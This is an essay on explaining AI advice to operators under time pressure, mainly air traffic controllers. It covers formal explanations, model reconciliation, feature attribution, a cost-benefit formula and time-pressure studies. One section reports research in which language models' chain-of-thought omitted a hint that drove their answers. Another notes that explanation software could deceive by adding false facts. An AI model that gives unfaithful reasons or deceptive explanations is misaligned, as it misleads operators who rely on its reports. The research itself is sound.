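Ignatiev and colleagues prove that each kind of explanation determines the other. A hitting set shares at least one member with every set in a collection, and the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones. In this example, a hitting set must contain x₁ to meet {x₁}, and either x₂ or x₃ to meet {x₂, x₃}, so the two abductive explanations are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. The same procedure recovers the contrastive explanations from the abductive ones. Software can use this relationship to list every explanation of both kinds.

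All four explanations are valid, and logic does not rank them. The two abductive ones are even the same length. A controller who suspects that the flight plan is out of date needs {x₁, x₂}, which shows that the alert would sound anyway, while one who distrusts the radar needs {x₁, x₃}. For a controller planning a climb, {x₁} is the useful one. If she is planning a turn, {x₂, x₃} shows her that the alert will continue until someone also updates the flight plan. Which explanation a controller needs depends on what van Fraassen called the contrast class and the relevance relation.

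### Longer explanations and ways to shorten them

Abductive explanations can also be too long to help. Changing any one of six inputs can change the 15-degree advisory: the two speeds, the two distances to the crossing point, the minimum separation and the step size. An abductive explanation must therefore include all six. If the northbound aircraft slows to 430 knots, the advisory becomes 20 degrees, and if the eastbound aircraft does so instead, it becomes 10 degrees. A 9-mile minimum separation changes it to 25 degrees, and 1-degree steps change it to 12 degrees. If either aircraft were 24 miles from the crossing point instead of 36, no turn would be necessary.

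Each input is therefore a contrastive explanation by itself. Any hitting set must contain all six inputs, so the only abductive explanation is the complete list. It is minimal and valid, but the controller learns almost nothing from it. "The smallest turn that meets the minimum" is more informative because it describes the rule f applies, which the formal definition leaves out of the explanation.

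The number of explanations can grow even faster than their length. If an alarm sounds when at least 6 of its 12 sensors have triggered, and all 12 have, then any six are enough to guarantee the alarm, so there are 924 abductive explanations of equal length. With 20 triggered sensors and a threshold of 10, there are 184,756.

*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) reports the size of abductive explanations for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The explanations contained an average of 5.6 inputs on a data set with 12 inputs, but only 1.7 on one with 21, so a data set with more inputs doesn't always produce longer explanations.

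Explanations of image classifiers can be much longer. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) studied networks that classify a picture by comparing it with stored examples, a design that its supporters consider easy to interpret. The minimal sets of comparisons that guaranteed the result were so large that the paper calls them "arguably not human-interpretable". Wrong classifications also tended to have larger explanations. If that holds for other systems, an operator could treat a long explanation as a warning even when she has no time to read it.

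One remedy is to look for the shortest abductive explanation instead of any minimal one. A minimal set has no superfluous members, but a different set may still be smaller. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) notes that finding the smallest is generally harder, because the search must cover all abductive explanations. Several explanations can also tie for shortest, as in the alert example.

Probabilistic explanations are shorter because they allow some exceptions. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) requires an explanation to contain at most k inputs and to preserve the output with probability at least τ when those inputs are fixed. Suppose each forecast in the alert example shows a conflict 90% of the time, independently of the other. Fixing x₁ alone then preserves the alert with probability 0.99, so "they share a level" is an acceptable explanation at τ = 0.99. If the two forecasts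 always agree, the probability falls to 0.90 and the same explanation fails.

The shorter explanation therefore depends on an assumption about which situations are likely. It also leaves out the exceptions, which may be the cases in which a controller most needs to know why the alert is behaving that way. Finding an explanation within a size limit is also computationally very hard for random forests and neural networks, even when no exceptions are allowed. The popular method Anchors avoids much of this computation by adding inputs until the prediction is stable enough, but it has no formal guarantee of brevity and can always reach its target by including every input.

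Other researchers keep the guarantee but give up exact minimality. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calculates bounds on a neural network's behaviour and uses them to discard inputs that cannot matter. On medium and large networks, its explanations were smaller and quicker to compute than those of an earlier method, VERIX+. Because the bounds are approximate, some unnecessary inputs may remain, so *FAME* also measures how far an explanation could be from a minimal one.

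*Delivering Inflated Explanations* replaces the exact values in an explanation with the ranges over which the output stays the same. Of these methods, this one comes closest to showing a controller when to refuse an advisory. In the crossing example, with the other five inputs unchanged, the advisory remains 15 degrees as long as the northbound aircraft is making between about 441 and 492 knots. The list of inputs is no shorter, but a controller who knows about the headwind can see at once that 430 knots is outside the range.

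### Faithful and plausible explanations

A formally valid explanation may still be wrong about how the system reached its output. Suppose the alert program checks the level and the radar first, finds a conflict and stops without reading the flight plans. "They share a level and their flight plans conflict" is still a valid abductive explanation, because those facts would have guaranteed the alert, but it is not faithful, because the program never used the flight plans. The formal definitions depend only on which output each input produces, so two programs that always give the same answers have the same explanations, even if they work differently.

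*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes instructions for language models to avoid two ways of being unfaithful, which are giving reasons that were not their real ones and leaving out something that affected the answer.

Language models can write fluent and sensible reasons for almost any answer, which makes it hard to tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one. Many write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints in questions to test whether these steps reflect what led to the answer. According to the summary in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), models frequently based their answers on the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. A reader would see an orderly argument for the answer with no sign of the hint.

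The problem may be smaller in some models than in others. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, though the experiment used only one type of hint and one set of exam-style questions. These findings don't give an error rate for a tool that advises controllers, but they do mean that a convincing explanation from a language model is poor evidence of how the model reached its advice.

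A better check is to change the supposed reason and see whether the answer changes accordingly. *Position* (2026) describes such a test, which changes the factors presented as decisive in a model's reasoning and compares the new answer with the one the reasoning implies. The same test would expose the program that looks up a standard 15-degree turn and then reports that it chose the smallest safe one. If that explanation were faithful, entering 430 knots for the northbound aircraft would change the advisory to 20 degrees, but the program would still advise 15.

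Engineers can run that test before a tool enters service, but a controller with an aircraft to turn has to judge the explanation as it stands. An unfaithful explanation can mislead her about when the advice will change, even if it fits her expectations. A faithful explanation may not help her either. Early expert systems, which applied rules gathered from specialists, could print the exact chain of inferences behind a conclusion. Walton notes that such a trace may not help a user understand the conclusion if they lack the knowledge built into the system.

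## When the explanation does not connect with what the operator knows

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions for reaching a goal, have built a theory of explanation around this missing knowledge. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) point out that earlier planning programs mostly explained a plan in terms of their own model of the task. The paper calls this a "soliloquy". Such an explanation may satisfy an engineer who knows the program's internals, but most people picture the task differently, so the best plan in the program's model can look wasteful or even impossible to them. The explanation therefore has to supply the difference between the two models, which the paper calls model reconciliation.

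A program could instead choose a plan that already makes sense to the person. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a way to score plans by how far they are from the ones the person expects. But the plan the person expects may be worse than the program's own, or may not work at all.

### The robot that tucks in its arm

Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a mobile robot that may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before moving. To carry a block across a room, its best plan is to pick up the block, tuck in its arm (which also lowers its torso), move, and put the block down. Someone who knows none of this expects the robot to pick up the block and move, so tucking in the arm looks like a wasted step.

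This person lacks three facts:

1. Moving requires a tucked arm.
2. Moving requires a lowered torso.
3. Tucking the arm lowers the torso.

The first fact alone is enough to make the plan look right. In the paper's notation, π* is the robot's plan, M̂ is the person's model after the explanation, C(π*, M̂) is the cost of the plan in that model, and C*(M̂) is the cost of the cheapest plan in it. An explanation is "complete" if the two costs are equal:

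C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂)

The shortest complete explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Suppose she later finds out that moving requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking lowers it. She would then think the robot must tuck its arm and then crouch, so its plan would seem to be missing a step. An explanation that gives the second and third facts is twice as long, but nothing she learns afterwards about the robot's model can make the plan look wrong again.

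Chakraborti and colleagues tested how quickly a computer could find such explanations. They simulated a person's model by randomly deleting facts from the program's own, and did not test the explanations on people. With ten facts deleted, the shortest complete explanation contained two or three facts in one standard planning problem and one or two in another. In a third problem, with five deleted, it contained four or five, which was all or nearly all of the missing facts. The search took between 2 and 19 seconds when the models differed by three facts, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they differed by ten. The controller in the original crossing example had 67 seconds to start the turn. Faster computers and approximate methods shorten the search, but the search time grew exponentially with the number of differences.

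### A wind report the controller lacks

Suppose a different controller in the crossing example is content with the legal minimum of 5 miles. The northbound aircraft is about to meet a headwind that will hold it to 430 knots. The software has a report of this wind and advises 20 degrees. The controller does not have the report, so she still expects 480 knots, at which 15 degrees would be enough.

"This is the smallest turn that meets the minimum" is a valid explanation here, but it makes matters worse. The statement is false by her own figures, so she has good reason to think the software has miscalculated.

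Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, set out a logical version of model reconciliation that shows what is missing. The person's knowledge is a set of statements, KBₕ. The output to be explained is φ. It follows from the machine's knowledge, KBₐ, but not from the person's. An explanation consists of a set of statements to add, ε⁺, taken from KBₐ, and a set to withdraw, ε⁻, taken from KBₕ, such that:

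(KBₕ ∪ ε⁺) \ ε⁻ ⊨ φ

The symbol ⊨ means that the statements on its left logically guarantee the one on its right.

| | Software | Controller before the explanation | Controller after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northbound aircraft's speed | 430 knots | 480 knots | 430 knots |
| Rule for choosing a turn | Smallest 5-degree step that leaves 5 miles | The same | The same |
| Turn that follows | 20° | 15° | 20° |

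The explanation adds "the northbound aircraft will make 430 knots" and withdraws "the northbound aircraft will make 480 knots". It needs only one new fact, whereas the formal explanation of the original 15-degree advisory had to list all six inputs because it did not account for what the controller knew. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) gives a procedure for finding the smallest addition. The procedure first removes a minimal set of the person's statements that conflict with the machine's, then uses the hitting-set relationship to search for the fewest new statements to add.

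The added statements must come from the machine's own knowledge. If the software falsely told the controller that it works to a 7-mile minimum, 20 degrees would follow from her own figure of 480 knots, and she might find that easier to believe than an unseen headwind. Chakraborti and colleagues impose the same restriction and acknowledge that a planner without it could deceive people.

There is often more than one shortest explanation. The software could tell the controller that the northbound aircraft will make 430 knots, or that it will reach the crossing about half a minute later than she expects. Given the distance, these are equivalent, but the second may be more useful to someone picturing where the two aircraft will be. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that users value theoretically equivalent updates differently.

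A more serious weakness is the assumption, which Vasileiou and colleagues state openly, that the machine's model is correct. Suppose instead that, as in the first section, the controller knows about the headwind and the software does not, and the software advises 15 degrees. To reconcile the models, she would replace "430 knots" with "480 knots". The advisory would then follow from what she believes, but the aircraft would pass 4.5 miles apart. The explanation succeeds by the formal definition, yet the controller would be right to refuse it.

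Operators therefore also need a way to correct the machine. Chakraborti and colleagues allow that a person might respond to an explanation by negotiating a change to the robot's model. Fennedy and colleagues suggest that controllers could explain to a system why they accepted one advisory and rejected another, so that it learns from them. Typing "headwind, 430 knots", for example, would give the system more to learn from than just pressing "reject".

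The operator and the machine can differ in their preferences as well as their facts. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) notes that preferences could also count as part of a model, in which case reconciliation still applies. But a controller who wants 9 miles is not mistaken about any fact, and it is much less clear that she should give up her preference because the software has a different one.

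### One step that the hearer cannot justify

Model reconciliation also assumes that people work out the consequences of what they know. Chakraborti and colleagues treat the person as able to plan as well as the machine. A controller told only about the 430 knots would have to calculate the closest approach for each turn herself before she could see why 20 degrees was the answer.

Luo, Studer and Dastani (2023), in *Providing personalized Explanations*, drop that assumption. In their model of a conversation, people have limited reasoning powers and may not connect things they already believe, which is why they need explanations. An explanation is a tree of statements that leads step by step from hypotheses, which it doesn't argue for, to the claim. The hearer understands it if and only if she can justify every hypothesis and every step.

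The full explanation of the 20-degree turn might go like this:

- **A.** A pilot at a lower level has reported a 50-knot headwind.
- **B.** Therefore the northbound aircraft will make 430 knots.
- **C.** Therefore a 15-degree turn would leave 4.5 miles.
- **D.** Therefore the software advises 20 degrees.

The controller heard the pilot's report, so she can justify A. She can check the distance in C with a measuring tool on her display, and she knows the rule that leads from C to D. But the step from A to B relies on a weather model that estimates the wind at one level from reports at another. She has never heard of this model, and in her experience the wind can differ a lot between levels.

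Luo and colleagues represent a justification as a term built up from its parts. If a is the controller's justification for A, and d₁, d₂ and d₃ are her justifications for the three steps, her justification for D is:

d₃ · (d₂ · (d₁ · a))

Because she has no d₁, she has to put a variable, x, in place of her justification for B:

d₃ · (d₂ · x)

A variable marks an open assumption. Luo and colleagues count an explanation as understood only if the final term contains no variables, so this one does not count as understood. Every statement in it is true and the weather model may be excellent, but she has no grounds of her own for accepting B, and C and D both depend on B.

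Her feedback can show the software where the problem is. In the conversational model she marks each statement 1 or 0, and here she would give A a 1 and the others 0. The failed step is the one where the marks change from 1 to 0, here the step from A to B. The marks for C and D don't show whether she could follow the later steps, because she would give those statements a 0 either way.

The explainer can then fill the gap or support the same claim in another way. Luo and colleagues have it choose the explanation with the fewest elements the hearer might be unable to justify, and break ties by choosing the one with the fewest steps. For this controller, it might be better to start with the fact that an aircraft ahead, on the same route and at the same level, has just slowed from 480 to 430 knots. She can see that on her own radar, and she doesn't need a weather model to expect the next aircraft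 to slow down too.

Luo and colleagues' condition for understanding an explanation is stricter than the ordinary one. A controller might follow every step but suspect that the pilot's report is out of date. She can say why the software advised 20 degrees, and that it would have advised 15 without the headwind. Under their definition she still doesn't understand the explanation, because she can't justify its first statement. In their logic, every justified statement is also believed and true, so nobody in the model can understand an explanation while disbelieving its premises, although real operators often do.

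Operators also act on output they could not justify step by step, as the Spanish flow planners did with the delay algorithm CASA. The condition is best read as describing when an explanation can persuade by its own reasoning. An operator who is missing a step in that reasoning may still accept the advisory because the system has a good record, or because a colleague vouches for the weather model.

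### Estimating what the operator knows

The machine can supply a missing fact only if it can detect that the operator lacks it. Chakraborti and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the machine has the person's model, written in the same formal language as its own, although they say that in practice the machine would have to learn that model. Vasileiou and colleagues suggest approximating the person's model from past interactions and acknowledge that in the worst case it may be empty.

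Leaving KBₕ empty is safe but makes the explanation long. The added statements have to guarantee the output by themselves, so the controller receives the whole derivation, including the rules she has known since training. A wrong estimate can do more harm. If KBₕ wrongly includes the wind report, the software will leave out the one fact she needs and tell her only that 20 degrees is the smallest safe turn.

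In a control room, part of estimating what a controller knows is easy. Controllers in one unit share their rules and much of their training, and the software could record which weather reports reached each display. It is much harder to tell whether a particular controller noticed a report twenty minutes ago and still remembers it.

One reply to the problem is to make the estimate uncertain. Vasileiou and colleagues attach a weight to each statement in the person's model. The probability of a possible state of the world, ω, then depends on the total weight of the statements that are true in it:

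P(ω) = exp(total weight of the statements true in ω) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the only relevant statement is "the northbound aircraft will make 480 knots", with a weight of 2, its probability is e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. The best explanation raises the probability of the output in the person's model while conflicting with that model as little as possible. Using weights avoids treating a guess as a certainty, but someone still has to choose them, and a controller's beliefs can change with each radio call.

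Asking the person is more direct. The step-by-step feedback that Luo and colleagues describe lets the explainer learn during the conversation what the hearer can justify. They prove that the conversation can succeed if the explainer has an explanation the hearer can understand. The proof assumes the feedback is truthful. A busy controller might mark every step 1 just to clear the screen, and the software would record that she was familiar with its weather model.

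The operator can also question the software. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, the user asks contrastive questions, each of which adds a constraint to the planning problem. In the crossing example, the controller might ask "Why not 15 degrees?" The software would plan again with a 15-degree turn imposed and report that it leaves 4.5 miles. She expected 6.6, so she now knows that her picture of the traffic differs from the software's and can look for the cause, starting with the speeds. This method doesn't require the software to infer what she believed. It depends on her being curious enough to ask, however, and some controllers in the Fennedy interviews lost interest in explanations once they had rejected the advice.

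Even a good model of the person does not determine what to tell her. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), an empirical follow-up that shares the original paper's main title, says that using such a model is itself a challenge because people have cognitive limits and unstated preferences.

### Take-off delays without operational relevance

The controllers in ARTIMATION's second experiment received explanations with plenty of facts and figures. The project had built a tool that predicted take-off delays. The developers used real data collected through EUROCONTROL, according to CORDIS's report on the project, *Transparent Artificial Intelligence and Automation to Air Traffic Management Systems*.

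The tool explained each prediction by feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs, or "features". If φ₀ is a baseline such as the average prediction, and φᵢ is the share of the i-th input, then:

prediction = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

The project compared three ways to calculate the shares. SHAP averages each input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. LIME makes small changes to the case, measures how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. DALEX is a software package that can add the inputs one after another and record how much each one changes the prediction.

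Fennedy and colleagues report that the controllers saw red bars for features that increased the delay, green bars for features that reduced it, and a blue bar for the final prediction. The controllers preferred DALEX and judged it more usable, but they criticized all three methods for failing to convey the "operational relevance" of the features.

Suppose a system predicts that a flight will be delayed by 18 minutes. It starts from a baseline of 10 minutes, adds 7 because the same aircraft is arriving late from its previous flight, adds 3 for the airline's code, and subtracts 2 for the hour of departure. The sum is correct. A controller sees at once why the late arrival matters, because the aircraft can't leave until it has come in. But nothing she knows explains why the airline's code should add 3 minutes. The figure might reflect slow boarding, a distant parking stand or a coincidence in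 the data. In the terms of Luo and colleagues, she can justify the hypothesis, because she can read the code on the flight plan, but not the step from the code to the delay.

Fennedy and colleagues describe the complaint in two slightly different ways. In one place they say the explanations failed to convey the features' relevance, and in another they say the features themselves were operationally irrelevant. If the airline's code stands for a known boarding problem, a developer can resolve the first complaint with a better label. If the feature really has no meaning for a controller, rewording won't help, and substituting a more familiar reason would make the explanation unfaithful, because the model did use the code. The developer would have to rebuild the model with inputs that controllers recognize.

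These results may come from very few people. CORDIS lists nine participants in an offline validation of the delay tool, but not how many were controllers. If the results come from those participants, the preference for DALEX is weak evidence about controllers in general. The complaint about relevance is more informative because it applied to all three methods.

Better calculation would not necessarily have answered it. *When a CBR in Hand is Better than Twins in the Bush* (2023) compared SHAP and LIME on another flight-delay model, whose predictions were wrong by 9.22 minutes on average. The contributions that SHAP assigned to the features added up almost exactly to the model's prediction. LIME's missed it by an average of 8.62 minutes, nearly as large as the model's own error. But SHAP did not have the same advantage when the researchers compared each method's feature importances with a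 benchmark from a more interpretable model. Contributions can therefore add up to the model's prediction even when their division among the features is questionable.

The interpretable model used case-based reasoning, which predicts a new flight's delay from similar past flights, and it was also more accurate, with an average error of 5.82 minutes. Past flights might mean more to controllers than coloured bars, because controllers can compare them with the current flight. CORDIS reports that ARTIMATION also adopted a causal model of take-off delay, intended to help users understand what causes a delay. A cause is more likely to fit what a controller already knows about how an airport works, and she or a colleague may be able to change it.

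## What it costs to read an explanation before a deadline

Even an explanation built from familiar causes takes time the operator needs for other things. Whether it is worth reading depends on how likely it is to keep her from making a mistake, how bad the mistake would be, and how much harm the delay would do.

### When reading pays

A simple inequality sets out the choice. Reading an explanation pays only if:

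p × d × L > c × t

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, and d is how much reading the explanation raises the operator's chance of catching the error. L is the loss she avoids by catching it, c is the loss from each second of delay, and t is the reading time in seconds.

Suppose 5% of a system's advisories are wrong, and reading the explanation raises a controller's chance of noticing an error by 40 percentage points. Acting on a wrong advisory does 100 units of harm, and each second of delay does 0.15. Reading then prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.4 × 100 = 2.0 units of harm. She should read a 10-second explanation, since the delay does only 1.5 units of harm, but not a 20-second one, which does 3.0. The break-even point is a little over 13 seconds.

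These figures are only illustrative, and the break-even point moves a long way when they change.

| Situation | Longest explanation worth reading |
|---|---|
| Figures as above | 13 seconds |
| Advice is wrong twice as often (p = 0.10) | 27 seconds |
| Each second costs three times as much (c = 0.45) | 4 seconds |
| Reading adds only 10 points to the chance of noticing (d = 0.1) | 3 seconds |

In air traffic control, a larger L also means a larger c, because much of c is the risk of the same kind of loss elsewhere in the sector while the controller is reading. If a loss of separation is ten times as bad as we assumed, a second of inattention is also roughly ten times as bad, and the break-even point hardly moves. So even a very large L doesn't make reading always worthwhile.

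The formula leaves out several things, of which the most important is probably good advice wrongly refused. An explanation can put an operator off a sound advisory, and since most advisories are sound, even a small effect of this kind adds up. Let f be the added chance that reading makes her refuse good advice, and M the cost of refusing it. The benefit of reading becomes:

p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × M

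With f = 0.05 and M = 20, the second term is 0.95 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.95. The benefit falls from 2.0 to 1.05, so the 10-second explanation is no longer worth reading. If the explanation instead leads her to take good advice she would have refused, f is negative and the benefit rises.

Reading can also make an operator less likely to catch an error, in which case d is negative and the explanation isn't worth reading, however short it is. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this. Participants relied on an AI's predictions more when a language model explained them, but much of the increase came on trials where the prediction was wrong. Their accuracy did not meaningfully change, and the most persuasive explanations made them much slower. The analysis by correct and incorrect predictions was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

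The formula also simplifies by holding c constant. In the crossing example, the controller's own 25-degree turn leaves 11 miles if she starts it at once, and still leaves the 9 miles she wants if she starts within about 49 seconds. For this conflict alone, she can spend most of that time reading with little harm, but each second beyond it takes her further below her margin. A constant c fits the rest of her sector better, because another aircraft may need her at any moment.

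Finally, t should be the extra time that reading takes, which may be less than the time spent looking at the explanation. If the controller would otherwise have measured the closest approach herself, an explanation that gives it may save her time. Some of the earlier studies reviewed in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) reported lower workload when an AI system gave more information about itself, while others reported higher workload or little difference.

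### Experts who recognise the situation

Experienced people often have little use for a chain of reasons because they don't reach their own decisions by working through one. The best-known account of how they decide is the recognition-primed decision model, which the psychologist Gary Klein developed from interviews with fire commanders in the 1980s. The commanders usually described considering only one course of action, although Klein and his colleagues had expected them to compare at least two.

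In Klein's model, an expert sees a situation as an example of a familiar type. She then knows which goals are realistic, which cues to watch, what should happen next and what people normally do. She imagines carrying out the normal action and, if she foresees no problems, does it. Otherwise she adjusts it or considers another typical action. She takes the first action that seems good enough rather than looking for the best. If events don't match her expectations, she reconsiders what type of situation it is.

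The controller in the crossing example sees two aircraft at the same level on crossing tracks, thinks of turning one behind the other with plenty of room, pictures a 25-degree turn and is satisfied. The explanation "This is the smallest turn that meets the minimum" compares the 15-degree turn with alternatives she never considered. In the formula, her d is close to zero. She would have noticed most bad advisories anyway by picturing what they would do, and the explanation doesn't help her notice the rest.

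By contrast, "The northbound aircraft is making 430 knots" is very quick to read and contradicts what she expected, which in Klein's model is what makes an expert look again. The model is therefore compatible with experts needing explanations. It implies that they can use a fact that doesn't fit their picture of the situation, or a preview of what an action will lead to, much more easily than a derivation.

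The model describes how experts decide but does not guarantee that they decide well. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, notes that Klein himself warned in 2009, writing with Daniel Kahneman, that heuristics and biases often shape expert intuition. A controller who recognises the wrong type of situation will feel just as sure as one who recognises the right type, and she is the person least likely to think reading an explanation is worth her time.

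An older experiment fits Klein's account. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, had 30 people build a house in the computer game Minecraft as quickly as possible with the help of a software robot. The robot gathered materials and crafted some of the parts, but only the human could build. Each participant worked with three robots that ran the same program. One gave no explanation, one showed a short phrase about what it was doing, and one displayed the small decision tree it used to choose its actions.

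A separate group of 48 people had already watched the game and answered questions about it. The short phrase and the decision tree both helped them understand the robot's decisions, and the tree also helped them predict what the robot would do next.

The explanations didn't make everyone faster. Paleja and colleagues divided the builders into 13 novices and 17 experts according to how quickly each had built the house alone. The novices finished significantly sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but not with the decision tree. The experts took longer when they had explanations. Those who saw only the tree for the robot's next action finished sooner than those who also saw a tree for how it inferred what the human was doing.

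Paleja and colleagues suggest that the robot already behaved much as the experts expected, so paying attention to the explanation hurt them more than it helped. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure where the experts were looking. The researchers also split the builders into two groups only after seeing that their times fell into two clusters, and 20 hours of Minecraft were enough to qualify for the study. These experts were fast players, very different from controllers with ten years on the job.

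The Minecraft players' opinions of the robot did not match their results. Novices and experts both rated the robot with the decision tree as more intelligent than the silent one and a better partner. A designer who relied on those ratings would have chosen the decision tree, even though it did not improve the novices' times. The experienced controllers in Toulouse, by contrast, disliked the fuller displays and wanted speed.

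In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task*, Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) compare types of explanation in a moving spaceflight simulator. They have good reason to measure the effects on performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and participants' preferences together.

### Experiments with a clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of a deadline by varying it in a puzzle where members of the public prescribed medicine to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. In one puzzle, brain fog led to low blood pressure, and an alien with low blood pressure that was also thirsty, bloated and suffering from migraine needed tranquilizers. The AI's advice came with a one-line explanation that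 named the intermediate symptom. In this case, it recommended tranquilizers because the alien had low blood pressure.

The best medicine, the one that accounted for the most symptoms, scored 1. A medicine that followed from the rules but accounted for fewer symptoms scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time and each of the other two kinds 20% of the time, so it would have averaged 0.70 on its own.

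In the main experiment, 316 people each worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Half of the groups saw no clock. The others saw one timer for the whole session and another that counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle. Some participants had no AI, some saw the AI's advice from the start, some had to answer before they saw it and could then change their answer, and others received a random mixture of the three.

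| | Score without timer | Score with timer | Seconds per puzzle without timer | Seconds per puzzle with timer | Followed flawed advice without timer | Followed flawed advice with timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | | |
| Advice from the start | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

"Flawed" advice here includes half-right medicines as well as wrong ones. Participants who saw the advice from the start copied it significantly more often when they had a timer (p = 0.008). They also scored far better than hurried participants without AI and took no longer. Using the advice was a sensible way for them to save time, although their results were only slightly better than the AI's own.

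The half-right medicines are like the 15-degree turn. A participant could check the explanation, find that the medicine did follow from the rules, and stop there. She had to work through the other rules to discover that another medicine was better, and she had been hoping to avoid that work. Swaroop and colleagues included these medicines because people could easily confirm that they were acceptable and so choose them too readily.

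Trained staff show a smaller effect. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. They first judged 20 images on their own, then judged the same 20 two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half the images.

Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0, for a person who kept her earlier estimate, to 1, for one who adopted the AI's. Reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). In 19 of 280 cases under each condition, the AI led someone to abandon a correct judgement about whether the tumour cells reached 25%, the level that one genetic test requires. The countdown seems to have made these mistakes worse, though there were too few to be sure. Their average error was 19 percentage points without the countdown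 and 28 with it.

The pathologists' screen also showed an explanation of the AI's estimate, with example images and markings on the cells the AI had detected. They had ten seconds to look at the tissue, the estimate and the explanation, and give an answer. Rosbach and colleagues point out that real pathologists feel pressed by the number of cases they have to get through, not by a time limit on each one. They can spend a minute on a hard case and make up the time on the next.

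Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found what looks like the opposite result. Their participants gave a first answer to spatial-reasoning or counting problems, then saw an AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. Giving them longer to make the final decision made them more likely to follow the AI.

The order of events may explain the difference. In Cao's experiment, people already had an answer when the suggestion arrived, and they kept it if they had no time to weigh the suggestion. The hurried participants in Swaroop's study who saw advice from the start had no answer of their own, so the AI's was the quickest one available. The pathologists had made their own estimates, but two weeks earlier. All three results fit the idea that people in a hurry keep the first answer they have. Swaroop's participants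 who answered before seeing the advice fit slightly less well, since they followed flawed advice slightly more often with a timer.

If that is right, the effect of a deadline should depend on how fast an operator recognises a situation. A trainee who is still working out the conflict when the advisory appears will tend to accept it, while an experienced controller who has already settled on 25 degrees will tend to refuse it.

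None of these experiments isolates what operators lose by reading an explanation. Swaroop and colleagues and Rosbach and colleagues showed an explanation with every piece of advice, so their results combine the effects of the advice and the explanation. Separating them would require an experiment that varies the explanation as well as the deadline and records how often operators catch wrong advice. We could then estimate d and t, whose values we have had to make up so far.

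### What the European regulator asks for

Designers of aviation systems have to make decisions before those estimates are available. EASA's definition of explainability already calls for appropriate detail and timing, and Issue 02 of its concept paper sets out what this means for a company seeking approval for a system.

The paper divides explainability by audience. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certifying authorities and accident investigators, who need to know how a model works or why it behaved as it did, and have days or months to find out. Operational explainability is for people who use the system at work, such as pilots and controllers.

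For these users, EASA asks the company to choose a level of abstraction that suits the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the trust people place in the system. The company should time explanations according to how urgent the situation is, what the user needs and how the explanation will affect the operation. Users should also be able to ask for more detail. The explanation should help them judge whether the system's decision is appropriate, which means d in the formula must be greater than zero.

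EASA sets no limit on explanations in seconds or words. This is reasonable, because the right limit for a flow planner working on tomorrow's traffic would be far too long for a controller with a minute to act. But the company then has to justify its own choice, and there is little evidence for any of the usual ones. EASA may also change the details in Issue 03.

### Shorter explanations

Shortening an explanation reduces t, but it may also reduce d. The 10-second explanation in the worked example has a net benefit of 0.5. A 20-second explanation would have to raise d from 0.4 to 0.7 to match that. If it raises d further, it is the better choice even under time pressure.

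Sanneman and colleagues use a method from information theory, the information bottleneck, to decide what to leave out. Let X be the full facts, Y what the person needs to know, and Z a simplified version of X. The method looks for the Z that maximizes:

I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)

I(Y; Z) is the number of bits the simplified version carries about what she needs, I(X; Z) is the number of bits it retains about the original facts, and β is the penalty for each retained bit.

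In the crossing example, suppose the northbound aircraft is equally likely to be flying at any of eight speeds, from 410 to 480 knots in steps of 10. Stating the exact speed then takes 3 bits. The software advises a 20-degree turn for the four lowest speeds and a 15-degree turn for the four highest, so identifying the turn takes only 1 bit. With β at 0.2, giving the exact speed scores 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4. Saying only "slow" or "normal" scores 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, because it uses 1 bit and still identifies the turn. If β is above 1, saying nothing scores best.

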